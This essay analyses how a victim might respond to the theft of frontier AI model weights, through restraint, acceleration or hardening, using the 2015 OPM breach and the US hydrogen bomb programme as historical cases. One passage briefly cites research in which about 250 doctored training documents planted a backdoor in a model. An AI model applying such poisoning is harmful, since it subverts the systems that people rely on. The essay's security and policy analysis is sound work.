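# Absorbing the theft of an AI model: restraint, acceleration and hardening

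## What a stolen model gives the thief and how the victim can absorb the loss

Absorbing the theft of an AI model means leaving the thief unpunished and responding only with the victim's own development and security work. The likely victims are the American companies that build the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Officials and researchers usually have China, or a Chinese company with state help, in mind as the thief, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are closest behind them. The victim can try to regain its lead by building its next model sooner, guarding it better, or both. How well that works depends on what the thief got and how fast each side moves afterwards.

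### What is in the file

A trained model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. The finished weights are stored in what amounts to one computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would cope with such a theft, quotes researchers at RAND, an American research institute, on why developers should guard a model's weights above all else. The weights condense the computing power, processed data and algorithmic improvements that the developer paid for. The RAND researchers add that in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, makes a similar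 claim without limiting it to some cases. It treats holding the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without having spent the hundreds of millions of dollars.

As far as the model itself goes, theft leaves the thief nearly level with the victim. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the thief has a working system on the first day and can fine-tune it (train it further on examples it chooses) for hacking, surveillance or military work. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and was arguing for a tougher American response. The thief also learns what the victim can do. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission the same month, pointed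 to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding software flaws. Outsiders in China had no way to try it, so a Chinese agency would have to steal it to learn its abilities.

A capable model can also help with AI research by writing code, running experiments and helping to build its own successor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that American firms may be widening their lead by using their models this way. A thief who has the weights can use the model for the same work. The thief can also train the stolen model further, or use it to generate as much training data for other models as they want, with no provider monitoring the account.

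The thief mostly lacks the means to make the next model. The obvious shortage is chips, since the value of an AI research assistant is roughly proportional to the number of copies its owner can keep running. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) describes computer chips as America's one undeniable advantage over China. Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, according to Lohn, which eases the shortage but doesn't end it. The thief also lacks the training data. The weights contain what the model learned from the data, but nobody can recover the data from them to repeat the training run.

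A thief may also lack the developer's know-how. Lohn compares the problem with extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Stolen designs for the machine get a thief only part of the way, because keeping it running takes decades of experience that engineers carry in their heads. The comparison fits building the next model better than using the stolen one, which runs as it is. Know-how is also becoming easier to steal, since companies are now writing it down so that AI agents can use it, and Lohn warns that a hacker can copy those files like any others. Still, the stolen model file doesn't contain the results of the developer's experiments, including the failures, or the successor already under way. Mahmood notes that experiments of this kind consume most of the computing power at many leading developers.

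A thief would also have some reason to distrust the stolen model. Both witnesses cite research in which about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Mahmood raises this as a danger to American models, but it applies equally to anyone planning to run a military on a model that a rival trained.

### Distillation and stolen research secrets

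People often use "model theft" for two other things. One is unauthorized distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs without the owner's permission. The copier opens accounts with the victim, often under false names, sends thousands or millions of questions, and trains its own model on the answers. This copies capability without taking the weights, and the copier ends up with a different and usually weaker model. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale.

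The other is the theft of trade secrets about model designs, training methods, data processing and the running of data centres. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had taken more than two thousand pages about the company's AI technology, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. A thief has to do a lot of further work before such papers yield anything, whereas stolen weights can be run at once. But the papers help the thief build the next model, which the weights don't show how to do, so a thief who has both is in a much stronger position than one who has only one of them.

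A developer can store the model's weights securely and give few people access to them. Research secrets are harder to protect because a large staff needs them to do its job. Distillation works through normal use of the product, so the only way to prevent it completely is to stop selling the product.

### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over a hundred experts, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Mahmood repeats a claim from an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that insiders believe states regularly steal the weights of leading models. The claim doesn't include a model, date or thief, so it is hard to use as evidence. But the lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that none happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place, a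 victim may not notice for months, and a company that does notice has strong commercial reasons not to disclose it.

The closest thing to a confirmed case since then is a pair of break-ins in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks said that for a limited set of accounts the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, more explicitly listed a few customers' unfinished model weights among the data that the attackers reached. The motive seems to have been ordinary crime. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that investigators traced the first break-in to a well-known, financially motivated group, and 杨 wrote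 that the attackers wanted access tokens they could resell.

Weights can therefore leak through suppliers as well as directly from developers. But these were half-trained models belonging to customers of a hosting firm, there was no sign that a state was behind the operation, and no developer lost its lead. By early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed losing a leading model's weights, so all advice on how a victim should respond to such a loss is extrapolated from related cases.

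### What the victim can do

If a developer discovers that its best model has been stolen, it or its government can punish the thief with criminal charges, sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack or a cut in the supply of chips. Only governments can use most of these tools. A company acting alone can do little more than sue and close accounts.

The developer can accelerate by bringing its next model forward. It can add chips and staff, or take them from other work, including testing and safety research. The two approaches look the same from outside.

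The victim can harden its defenses, which does not affect the copy the thief already has but can make the next theft easier to detect, slower or more difficult. For a company, this means giving fewer people access to the weights, monitoring more tightly and isolating machines better. RAND grades this security from SL1 to SL5 by how capable an attacker the developer can keep out. Lohn would add government pressure through mandatory security rules, a duty to report break-ins, and no public help with energy or construction for developers that cannot show they can protect the technology.

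The victim can also carry on as planned. This can be reasonable if the thief lacks the chips to run the model at any scale, or if a successor is a few weeks from completion, because the stolen file then loses much of its value anyway.

Absorbing a theft means accelerating, hardening or both. How much the victim needs to do this depends on how large its lead was before the theft.

### How large the American lead is

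A lead is the number of months by which one developer's best model is ahead of a rival's. Evaluators usually measure it by scoring the rival's best model and finding how long ago the leader first reached that score. In April 2026, Mahmood put the lag of Chinese models at about seven months, based on an average since 2023 by the research group Epoch AI. Lohn put it at about half a year.

Other estimates from 2026 vary widely. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the same model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were held out, meaning developers could not train on them, which probably explains part of the difference.

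The choice of task matters at least as much. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that leading open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights, as most Chinese developers do) were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on extended exercises against simulated networks than on short, narrow tests. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as overturning older estimates of a six-to-twelve-month gap. That conclusion was hasty, because a win at web design is little evidence of skill in hacking or biology. CAISI based its first estimate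 of Kimi K3's cyber ability on only one benchmark of 41 tasks, and gave it a wide margin of error.

Some analysts measure the performance gap between Chinese and US models in percentages instead of months. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 percent in October. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

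These can all be true at once, because a percentage gap doesn't convert to a fixed number of months. On CAISI's scale, 400 points represent a tenfold rise in the odds of solving a task. A 400-point gain takes a model from solving half the tasks (even odds) to solving about 91 percent, and another 400 points take it to 99 percent. The two gains are equal on CAISI's scale, but the first adds 41 percentage points and the second only 8. As both countries' models near the top of a test, the percentage gap shrinks whether or not the trailing country is catching up.

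Published estimates of the gap mostly compare models that people can use, but a thief inside a laboratory would take the best model there, released or not. The real gap may therefore be larger than the public one. It may also be smaller, because China could be keeping very good models private, as Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, suggested in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Volz and Metz found in September that Western experts generally put the gap at around six months, which is a reasonable figure for rough calculations.

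### How long it takes to win a lead back

The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real pair of developers. A theft cuts the victim's lead to zero. Count progress in months of work at the victim's old pace, so that the victim normally advances at a pace of 1. If the victim now advances at pace *a* and the thief at pace *r*, then after *t* months the gap between them is (*a* − *r*) × *t*. Setting that equal to the old lead *L* gives the time to recover it:

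*t* = *L* / (*a* − *r*)

If the victim had a six-month lead and continues at its normal pace while the thief moves at half that pace, the victim needs 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12 months to regain its lead. The table also includes a victim that speeds up by a quarter, and a thief that uses the stolen model to speed up its research from 0.5 to 0.75 of the victim's normal pace.

| | Thief at *r* = 0.5 | Thief at *r* = 0.75 |
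|---|---|---|
| Victim at *a* = 1 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Victim at *a* = 1.25 | 8 months | 12 months |

If the stolen model helps the thief this much, a victim that speeds up by a quarter only gets back to the 12 months it would have needed anyway. The same extra effort saves 12 months in the right-hand column, where the thief is faster, compared with 4 in the left. The temptation to rush is therefore strongest when the stolen model has proved most useful to the thief. If *r* reaches *a*, the victim never regains its lead.

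That last case fits the record better than the table does. A follower moving at half the leader's pace would fall six months further behind every year. Epoch AI's figures show Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months since 2023, and Mahmood describes the gap as consistent, so *r* must have been close to 1 for most of that time. Taken at face value, this counts against any plan to absorb a theft by outrunning the thief.

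Mahmood instead reads the steady distance between follower and leader as a sign of copying, since independent research would be unlikely to keep it so even. If so, the follower owes part of its pace to the leader. A thief that caught up would have nothing left to copy, and would fall back to its own slower pace until the victim pulled ahead again. The argument is plausible but far from proven. Published papers and engineers who change jobs would also keep a follower at a steady distance, and Mahmood concedes that the contribution of distillation is hard to estimate.

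The formula also assumes that the theft wipes out the whole lead, but a thief short of chips may never fully catch up. It holds both paces fixed, though the stolen model becomes outdated. If the thief's boost to 0.75 lasts only six months, a victim at normal pace recovers in 15 months instead of 24. The formula also measures the lead in months of progress at the old pace. By the evaluators' backward-looking measure, a victim that has sped up to 1.25 needs 10 months to be six months ahead again, rather than the 8 in the table.

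More seriously, it leaves out the downsides of each response. A victim that reaches a pace of 1.25 by buying chips has the same entry in the table as one that gets there by dropping its safety tests. Hardening looks like pure waste because moving staff to security slows the next model (at a pace of 0.95, the 12 months become a little over 13), and the table omits the benefit, which is that the thief cannot simply steal again and erase the victim's new lead.

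The calculation also leaves out punishment, which could matter a lot and which a victim gives up if it chooses restraint. If a government answered the theft with chip controls tight enough to slow the thief from 0.75 back to 0.5 of the victim's normal pace, the victim would recover in 12 months instead of 24 while working at that normal pace. It would gain as much as it would by speeding up by a quarter, without cutting any testing.

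## The 2015 theft of US personnel records and the reasons not to punish

In 2015 the US government had to weigh punishing a very large theft against the harm that punishment would do to the US itself. Hackers had copied millions of files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, and American officials privately had little doubt that China was responsible. The Obama administration considered retaliation for months, but it mainly responded by warning the people in the files and tightening security on federal computers. The case is a good example of restraint combined with hardening, but not of acceleration, because a personnel office has no lead to win back.

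### What the thieves took

OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* describes two related break-ins. In one, the thieves took the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former employees, with names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers. In the other, they took background investigation records on 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation, and most of the rest were applicants' spouses or partners. The background records covered health, criminal and financial history, along with relatives and acquaintances, and some included investigators' interview findings. Many people were in both sets, so the break-ins affected about 22.1 million people in total.

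In September OPM (2015) raised its count of stolen fingerprints from 1.1 million to 5.6 million. Victims cannot change their fingerprints as they would a stolen password, and OPM said that the scope for misusing the prints was limited for the moment but could grow as technology developed.

James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called the theft "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years" at a hearing published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *United States Cybersecurity Policy and Threats* (2016). He worried, among other things, that the records could help expose people working under cover. DW's *CIA withdraws officers from Beijing* (2015) cited a Washington Post report that the CIA had pulled a number of officers from the US embassy in Beijing after the breach. According to the subtitle of the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), the damage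 to national security would last "more than a generation". Nobody can check that figure yet, but the records lose value far more slowly than an AI model does.

### What the government said and did

On June 25 Clapper told an intelligence conference that China was the "leading suspect". *Top Intelligence Officials Warn Against Growing Threat Of Cyberattacks* (Welna, 2015) broadcast a recording of his next remark: "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". He added that the United States would not have hesitated for a minute if it had had the same opportunity. *OPM computer attack highlights bigger issue* (Garamone, 2015) reported that Clapper also said fear of unintended consequences was making it hard to choose a response, and that the country would have to pay more attention to defense in the meantime.

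In July the Washington Post reported that the administration had decided not to blame China publicly. The article, republished as SBS's *US avoids blaming China in data theft seen as fair game*, added that the government seemed to have held back from direct retaliation, including any attempt to corrupt or destroy the stolen data. Officials had not ruled out punishment. They could impose sanctions for another stated reason and tell Beijing privately that the OPM theft was part of the reason. Reuters' *US Unlikely to Blame China Publicly Over OPM Data Breach* (2015) also reported this possibility.

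On August 1, however, the New York Times journalist David Sanger reported in *US decides to retaliate against China's hacking* that the administration had concluded it must respond, because the theft was too large for the usual rules of espionage, but had not agreed on how. The options ranged from diplomatic protests and the expulsion of known Chinese agents to stronger measures that some officials thought would escalate the conflict. At the end of the month, Fortune (2015) relayed a report that officials were drafting sanctions on China over hacking, which would have been the first use of powers that President Obama had created that April.

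The United States had not imposed the sanctions when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. The two governments instead agreed not to knowingly conduct or support the hacking of companies for commercial gain. Clapper told the Senate Armed Services Committee that, as far as he knew, they had not agreed to stop spying on each other, so the deal did not cover a theft like the one at OPM.

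The July and August reports both rely on anonymous officials, but Clapper later confirmed the outcome on the record. He testified that the main response to the breach had been remediation, meaning public warnings and stronger defenses, according to C4ISRNET's *U.S. intelligence director questioned in Senate over responses to cyberattacks* (2017). A secret response remains possible, since Sanger had warned that any retaliation might not be obvious.

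### Thirty days of hardening

The government moved much faster on security. It began a "Cybersecurity Sprint" on June 12, according to a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Agencies had to patch critical flaws, scan for signs of intruders, identify their most important data and cut the number of privileged accounts, which have wide powers over a system. They also had to move staff to strong authentication, typically a hardware identity card instead of a password alone.

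The White House's *Strengthening & Enhancing Federal Cybersecurity for the 21st Century* reports that the share of civilian agency users with strong authentication rose from 42 to 72 percent, and the share among privileged users from 33 to nearly 75 percent. Thirteen of the largest agencies had strong authentication for about 95 percent of their privileged users. Defense Daily's *OMB Releases Cyber Sprint Results* adds that 14 of 24 agencies met the targets, so ten missed them despite emergency orders.

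The starting figures come from the agencies' previous quarterly reports, so some of the gain may predate the sprint. The results also measure how people logged in, not how many intruders the agencies kept out. Even so, this was a large change in a short time, and the government could make it without proving who the thief was or getting anything from China. An AI developer could also tighten its security after a theft without either of these, although protecting model weights from a capable state is much harder than issuing identity cards.

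### Why the government held back

The reason officials gave most openly was that American agencies do the same thing. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), told the Post, in the article SBS republished, "I don't blame the Chinese for this at all". At the Senate hearing, Clapper cited the saying about people in glass houses. John McCain, the committee's chairman, asked whether it was then okay for China to steal America's most important secrets, and Clapper replied that he hadn't called it a good thing, only something both countries did. This reasoning involves self-interest as well as fairness, because a country that spies as much as the United States has a lot to lose if governments start punishing each other's spies. One security official asked whether China would respond to American charges by indicting NSA staff.

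This reason carries over only partly to a stolen AI model. The United States treats stealing company secrets for commercial gain as off limits, and in 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers over alleged hacks of firms including U.S. Steel and Westinghouse. Leading models belong to companies, so a president could punish their theft and still distinguish commercial theft from espionage. In 2026 officials were considering penalties against Chinese AI firms just for copying models through their outputs. But a model that finds software flaws is also an obvious target for an intelligence agency, and the NSA would probably try to steal a better Chinese one.

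Proving who was responsible was also difficult, because officials would not reveal how they had traced the theft. According to the Post, they had probably intercepted foreign officials' communications. Clapper told the Senate that attribution means establishing where an intrusion came from, who carried it out and who ordered it, and that confidence in the OPM case differed among the three. A company whose model weights were stolen would find proof harder, because it has no intercepts of its own and would need a government to share some.

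According to Sanger, the White House could also decide against any meaningful response because China might retaliate against American firms or individuals. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, told the Senate that the government kept decisions on retaliatory cyberattacks at the national level, as it does with nuclear weapons, because of the risk of escalation. Punishment would also have come at a bad time. The Daily Beast's *Team Obama Knows China Is Behind the OPM Hack* points out that China was a party to the Iran nuclear talks, which were in their last stage when the government announced the full extent of the breach, and that Xi's visit was two months away.

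No penalty would get the records back. The government could at most try to destroy the thief's copy, and anyone who has had valuable files for months has probably made several copies.

### When restraint is rational

These reasons can go into a single comparison. It is the author's own, and the numbers are illustrative. Punishing pays only if:

(fall in the chance of another theft × its cost) + damage to the thief's use of the goods > direct cost + expected escalation loss + intelligence lost

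A huge loss is not in itself a reason to punish, because the only harm from the first theft that counts in the decision is the part that punishment can still prevent.

Suppose a theft of personnel records like OPM's does 100 units of harm, and the chance of another within a few years is 60 percent. If punishment would cut that chance to 50 percent, it would prevent an expected 10 units of harm. It would not limit the thief's use of the records already stolen, because reading them requires no supplies that sanctions could cut off. Suppose punishment would also do 3 units of direct harm to trade and diplomacy, 5 through escalation (a 10 percent chance of losing 50) and 6 through lost intelligence. That totals 14 units, more than the 10 it would prevent, so restraint is better.

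Restraint is only slightly better. Because the records stay valuable for so long, another similar theft would do great harm, and preventing it is the only benefit of punishing here. If the next theft would do harm worth 200, punishing gains 20 and becomes the right choice. The case for restraint when stolen goods stay valuable for a long time therefore depends on doubting that punishment deters.

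Now suppose a stolen model does 40 units of harm in total, because a successor outdates it within a year, and that the monthly harm falls steadily to zero over the 12 months. Unlike a file of records, the model needs chips, so suppose also that a penalty restricting the thief's chip supply would halve the remaining harm. Imposed after two months, when 69 percent of the harm is still to come, the penalty prevents about 14 units. Imposed after eight months, when only 11 percent is left, it prevents about 2. The next theft would take the successor and do another 40 units of harm, so cutting its chance by 10 percentage points would prevent 4 units on average.

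| | Records | Model, penalty after 2 months | Model, penalty after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring the next theft | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Damage to the thief's use | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Total gain | 10 | 18 | 6 |
| Total cost | 14 | 14 | 14 |

A penalty on chips is worthwhile only if it comes quickly. The OPM case gives little reason to expect that. More than three months after the agency discovered the theft of the background records, Senator Kelly Ayotte was still asking what the government was going to do about it. The middle column also overstates the case for punishment by assuming that chip controls have no greater drawbacks than other penalties, when they would mean lost sales and probably Chinese countermeasures. However, it leaves out one benefit of the controls, which is that they would also slow the thief's next model.

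Restraint is rational when a penalty would do little to deter the next theft or make the stolen material less useful, and when proving guilt or escalating the dispute would seriously harm the victim. Hardening strengthens the case for restraint because it leaves less risk for punishment to reduce. If punishment removes a sixth of the chance of another records theft, it lowers a 60 percent chance by 10 percentage points. If better security has already cut that chance to 30 percent, punishment lowers it by only 5. A victim that cannot secure its systems therefore has more reason to want the thief punished.

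### The objection that unpunished theft invites more

Other states also see what a thief gets away with, and the reasoning so far leaves them out. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, told the Post that arrests and expulsions had been important in deterring Cold War spying. Hackers working from China or Russia face neither, and Knake thought the United States was in effect telling its rivals that they could now spy far more with fewer consequences. If he is right, punishing one thief would discourage many others for years, and the 10-point fall in the example is too small.

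Clapper partly agreed. At the same House hearing on September 10, 2015, where he warned against throwing rocks, he said that muted responses to most cyberattacks had created a permissive environment (Dilanian, 2015, *Intelligence chief*).

The thefts did continue, but that is weaker evidence against restraint than it seems. Lawfare's *Disconcerting U.S. Cyber Deterrence Troubles Continue* lists intrusions at airlines in mid-2015 among those attributed to China. But United Airlines detected its intruders in May or early June, before the administration had decided anything about OPM, so restraint over OPM can't have encouraged them. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a contractor group with Chinese intelligence and military clients that operated from 2018 to June 2026 and broke into Department of Energy laboratories. The group began work four years after the United States charged the five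 Chinese officers, so its long operation is as much evidence against punishment as against restraint.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the objection directly to AI in *AI Security Priorities*, a research and policy agenda based on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts. Their summary table ranks a national deterrence strategy first in importance, although the section on it is labelled "#10". They want the US government to commit credibly to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if a state steals model weights. A detailed, largely classified policy would guide officials, and a shorter, vaguer public statement would warn potential thieves.

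Their best argument is that if a government punishes a theft it never threatened to punish, it faces the consequences of escalation when it is too late to prevent the theft. A threat made beforehand has much milder consequences if it works. Gekker and colleagues also warn that a rigid promise could force an unsuitable response, that naming AI systems as strategic assets could advertise their value and weakness, and that public proof would still be hard to produce.

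### How far retaliation has changed behavior

The reply is that retaliation in cyberspace has a poor record as a deterrent. In a 2019 study for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen analyzed 272 state cyber operations from 2000 to 2016, more than half of them espionage. They concluded that attacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them. If that holds for stolen records, the gain of 10 in the example disappears, leaving only the loss of 14 from punishing.

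The same line of research weakens one of the reasons for restraint. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, quoted by The Washington Post, described an emerging consensus that cyberattacks are not unusually escalatory. If the expected loss from escalation falls from 5 to 1, the total loss from punishing the theft of records is 10, which equals the benefit, provided that punishment still deters. Anyone who accepts both findings should still choose restraint, but on the grounds that punishment achieves little rather than that it is dangerous.

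The evidence on other penalties is thinner. A study for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) found that criminal charges may discourage some individuals from hacking for a state, but that arrests are uncommon and the usual arguments for deterrence are too simple. According to Computer Weekly, a study by Gonzalo Saiz of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that sanctions can complicate hackers' operations and raise their costs without deterring everyone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals* reports that the study also found little consistent data on whether sanctions reduce hostile activity, so their effect is unknown. Clapper credited the threat of sanctions in 2015 with bringing a Chinese minister to Washington for talks, but when McCain asked whether he was optimistic about the resulting agreement, Clapper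 said no.

Historical data also omit the attacks that threats prevented. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, addressed this with a wargame in which players chose an action, saw any threats from their rivals, and could then change it before acting. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped planned cyber operations about as often as they stopped planned conventional attacks. However, players seldom made threats over cyber operations, apparently because they regarded hacking as inevitable.

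This is the best evidence for what Gekker and colleagues propose, but it concerns warnings given before an operation, whereas the administration in 2015 was considering punishment for a theft that had already happened. A real thief also expects to stay hidden, and may doubt that the victim would follow through. In six American war games described by the Council on Foreign Relations, none of the "blue" teams responded to large cyberattacks, even though the organizers had told them who the attacker was. A government that wants to deter the theft of a model would do best to announce in advance a penalty that it would still want to impose if the threat failed, such as a cut in chip supplies.

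## The US hydrogen bomb programme after Soviet atomic espionage

The United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1949, and early the next year it learned that a spy had helped the Soviet Union build its own. The government responded by pressing ahead with the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon. This is the best-documented case of a state trying to make up for a lost lead by accelerating to the next generation of weapons. The spy, Klaus Fuchs, was a German-born British physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1944 to 1946. He passed on research secrets rather than working bombs, so the case resembles the theft of an AI developer's know-how more than the theft of its model weights.

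An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, and its designers can make it almost as powerful as they like by adding fuel. American scientists had been thinking about such a weapon, which they called the Super, since 1942, but still had no working design in 1949.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 29, 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
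| October 30, 1949 | Scientific advisers recommend against an all-out effort on the Super |
| January 27, 1950 | Fuchs signs a confession in London |
| January 31, 1950 | President Truman orders work on the Super to continue |
| March 10, 1950 | Truman secretly orders preparations for mass production |
| November 1, 1952 | The US tests its first hydrogen bomb, Mike |
| August 12, 1953 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb with some fusion fuel |
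| March 1, 1954 | The US tests Castle Bravo |
| November 22, 1955 | The Soviet Union tests its first true hydrogen bomb |

### What pushed Truman

The Soviet test was enough to start the argument over the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos during the war, recommended against it. The military disagreed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in *The United States Military Position* (1949) that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not.

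Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history, describes how leaks and pressure from Congress built up in January until further delay seemed impossible. On January 31 three advisers recommended that Truman go ahead. He told them that the Russians' behavior left him no choice, and the meeting was over within ten minutes.

Fuchs had confessed four days before the first decision, but the discovery of his spying almost certainly did not cause it. According to Galison and Bernstein, Truman heard about Fuchs on February 1, the day after he announced his decision, and the commissioners heard on February 2. Some accounts do make the confession part of the decision. In Time's *The H-Bomb Delay*, the three advisers tensely discuss what Fuchs might have given the Russians on the day of the decision, and the physicist Herbert York also claimed that they already knew about the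 case. Galison and Bernstein found no evidence from the time for these accounts and a good deal against them.

Soviet spying contributed to the US hydrogen bomb programme, although nobody in Washington knew that at the time. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, estimate that Fuchs's information on the atomic bomb brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. Without his help, Truman might not have had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb until 1950 or 1951.

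News of Fuchs had more effect on the March order. In January Truman had told the Commission to find out whether the Super was possible, but left the scale of the effort open. Two generals then assessed what Fuchs knew, and the defense secretary, Louis Johnson, became alarmed that the Soviets might be much closer to a hydrogen bomb than anyone had thought. On February 24 he asked for an "all-out program". Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners, told officials on March 1 that he knew of no recent intelligence that justified reopening the question. Truman's order of March 10 committed the country to preparing for production before anyone knew whether the weapon would work. Galison and Bernstein think the Fuchs case and a bleak new study of how much atomic bombing would achieve in a war helped push Truman into this.

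The order could do little to speed up the research. Hewlett and Duncan note that the report Truman accepted on March 10 warned him that there was no way to hasten the essential tests. The order mainly expanded capacity. The Commission decided in May to build two new reactors, and most of the Los Alamos staff worked a six-day week through 1951.

### The missing idea

The Super was in essence a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, beside an atomic bomb. The bomb was supposed to heat the nearest deuterium until it fused, and the heat from that fusion would set off the rest. But deuterium needs about 400 million degrees to fuse, which is more than an atomic bomb produces. The designers therefore planned to add tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen that ignites more easily.

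In early 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated by hand that igniting the bomb's deuterium would take far more tritium than the designers had assumed. Hirsch and Mathews calculate that making one kilogram of tritium in a reactor means forgoing about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and the physicist Enrico Fermi then found that even if the deuterium caught fire, it would probably lose heat faster than it produced it and go out. In March, the month of Truman's second order, Ulam reported that the design looked like "a fizzle". As late as August, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) left open whether any such weapon was feasible.

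The laboratory could have learned much of this before Truman made any decision. Hans Bethe, who had led its theoretical work during the war, told Hirsch and Mathews that the data for the calculations had been available earlier. Richard Garwin, another weapons physicist, thought the key measurements had been available earlier too. He suspected that some people, perhaps including Edward Teller, the Super's main champion, had preferred optimistic assumptions to facts.

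The solution came in early 1951. Ulam proposed using an atomic bomb to compress a separate package of fusion fuel, and Teller suggested using the bomb's radiation to compress it. Highly compressed fuel loses its heat more slowly, so it can keep burning without large amounts of tritium. Bethe attributed the breakthrough to "a series of accidents". One was that Los Alamos had already planned, for other reasons, a test in which radiation carried the energy to a small amount of fusion fuel.

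The accelerated programme did achieve something. Bethe thought the calculations of Ulam and Fermi would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and a laboratory under a presidential order was less free to stop. But more money and longer hours could not produce the idea for a workable design on schedule.

Pressure to go faster continued after the breakthrough. In September 1951 Los Alamos proposed a full-scale test for November 1952, but Teller demanded that it take place four to six months sooner. Foster, then acting secretary of defense, asked in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* for a fresh review of the whole effort. The test took place on November 1, 1952, as Los Alamos had planned, and Bethe argued that Teller's date had never been possible.

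### What Fuchs's information was worth

Senator Millard Tydings, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in 1950 that Fuchs would save the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme "perhaps a year or more". Oppenheimer doubted it from the start. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the Super in April 1946 and left Los Alamos that June, so he knew only the design that failed. Oppenheimer told officials in February 1950 that if the Soviets had made any progress with that design, "they were marvelous indeed".

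Bethe agreed in a secret 1952 history of the programme, writing that every important point of the 1946 plan had turned out to be wrong and that Soviet scientists who followed it would have failed in the same way. Hirsch and Mathews obtained a censored copy in the 1980s. The New York Times' *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990) reported that, by the time they published, nuclear experts had concluded that Moscow learned almost nothing about the hydrogen bomb from Fuchs.

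A letter in Physics Today's *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* traces the idea of using radiation to compress fuel to a patent that Klaus Fuchs filed at Los Alamos in May 1946 with the mathematician John von Neumann. Fuchs therefore knew one piece of the eventual solution. But the Americans had the same patent and took until 1951 to see how to use it, so it probably did not save anyone else much time.

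The Soviets may have learned more from the American test, Mike. A hydrogen bomb exposes heavy atoms to an extremely dense burst of neutrons, and the unusual isotopes this creates drift around the world in the fallout. A skilled chemist can infer from them that the bomb compressed its fuel, which Bethe called "the key to the whole business". He thought the three years between Mike and the Soviet hydrogen bomb were about what a competent team would need to work this out and build its own. He said British scientists had told him they got the idea from Soviet debris.

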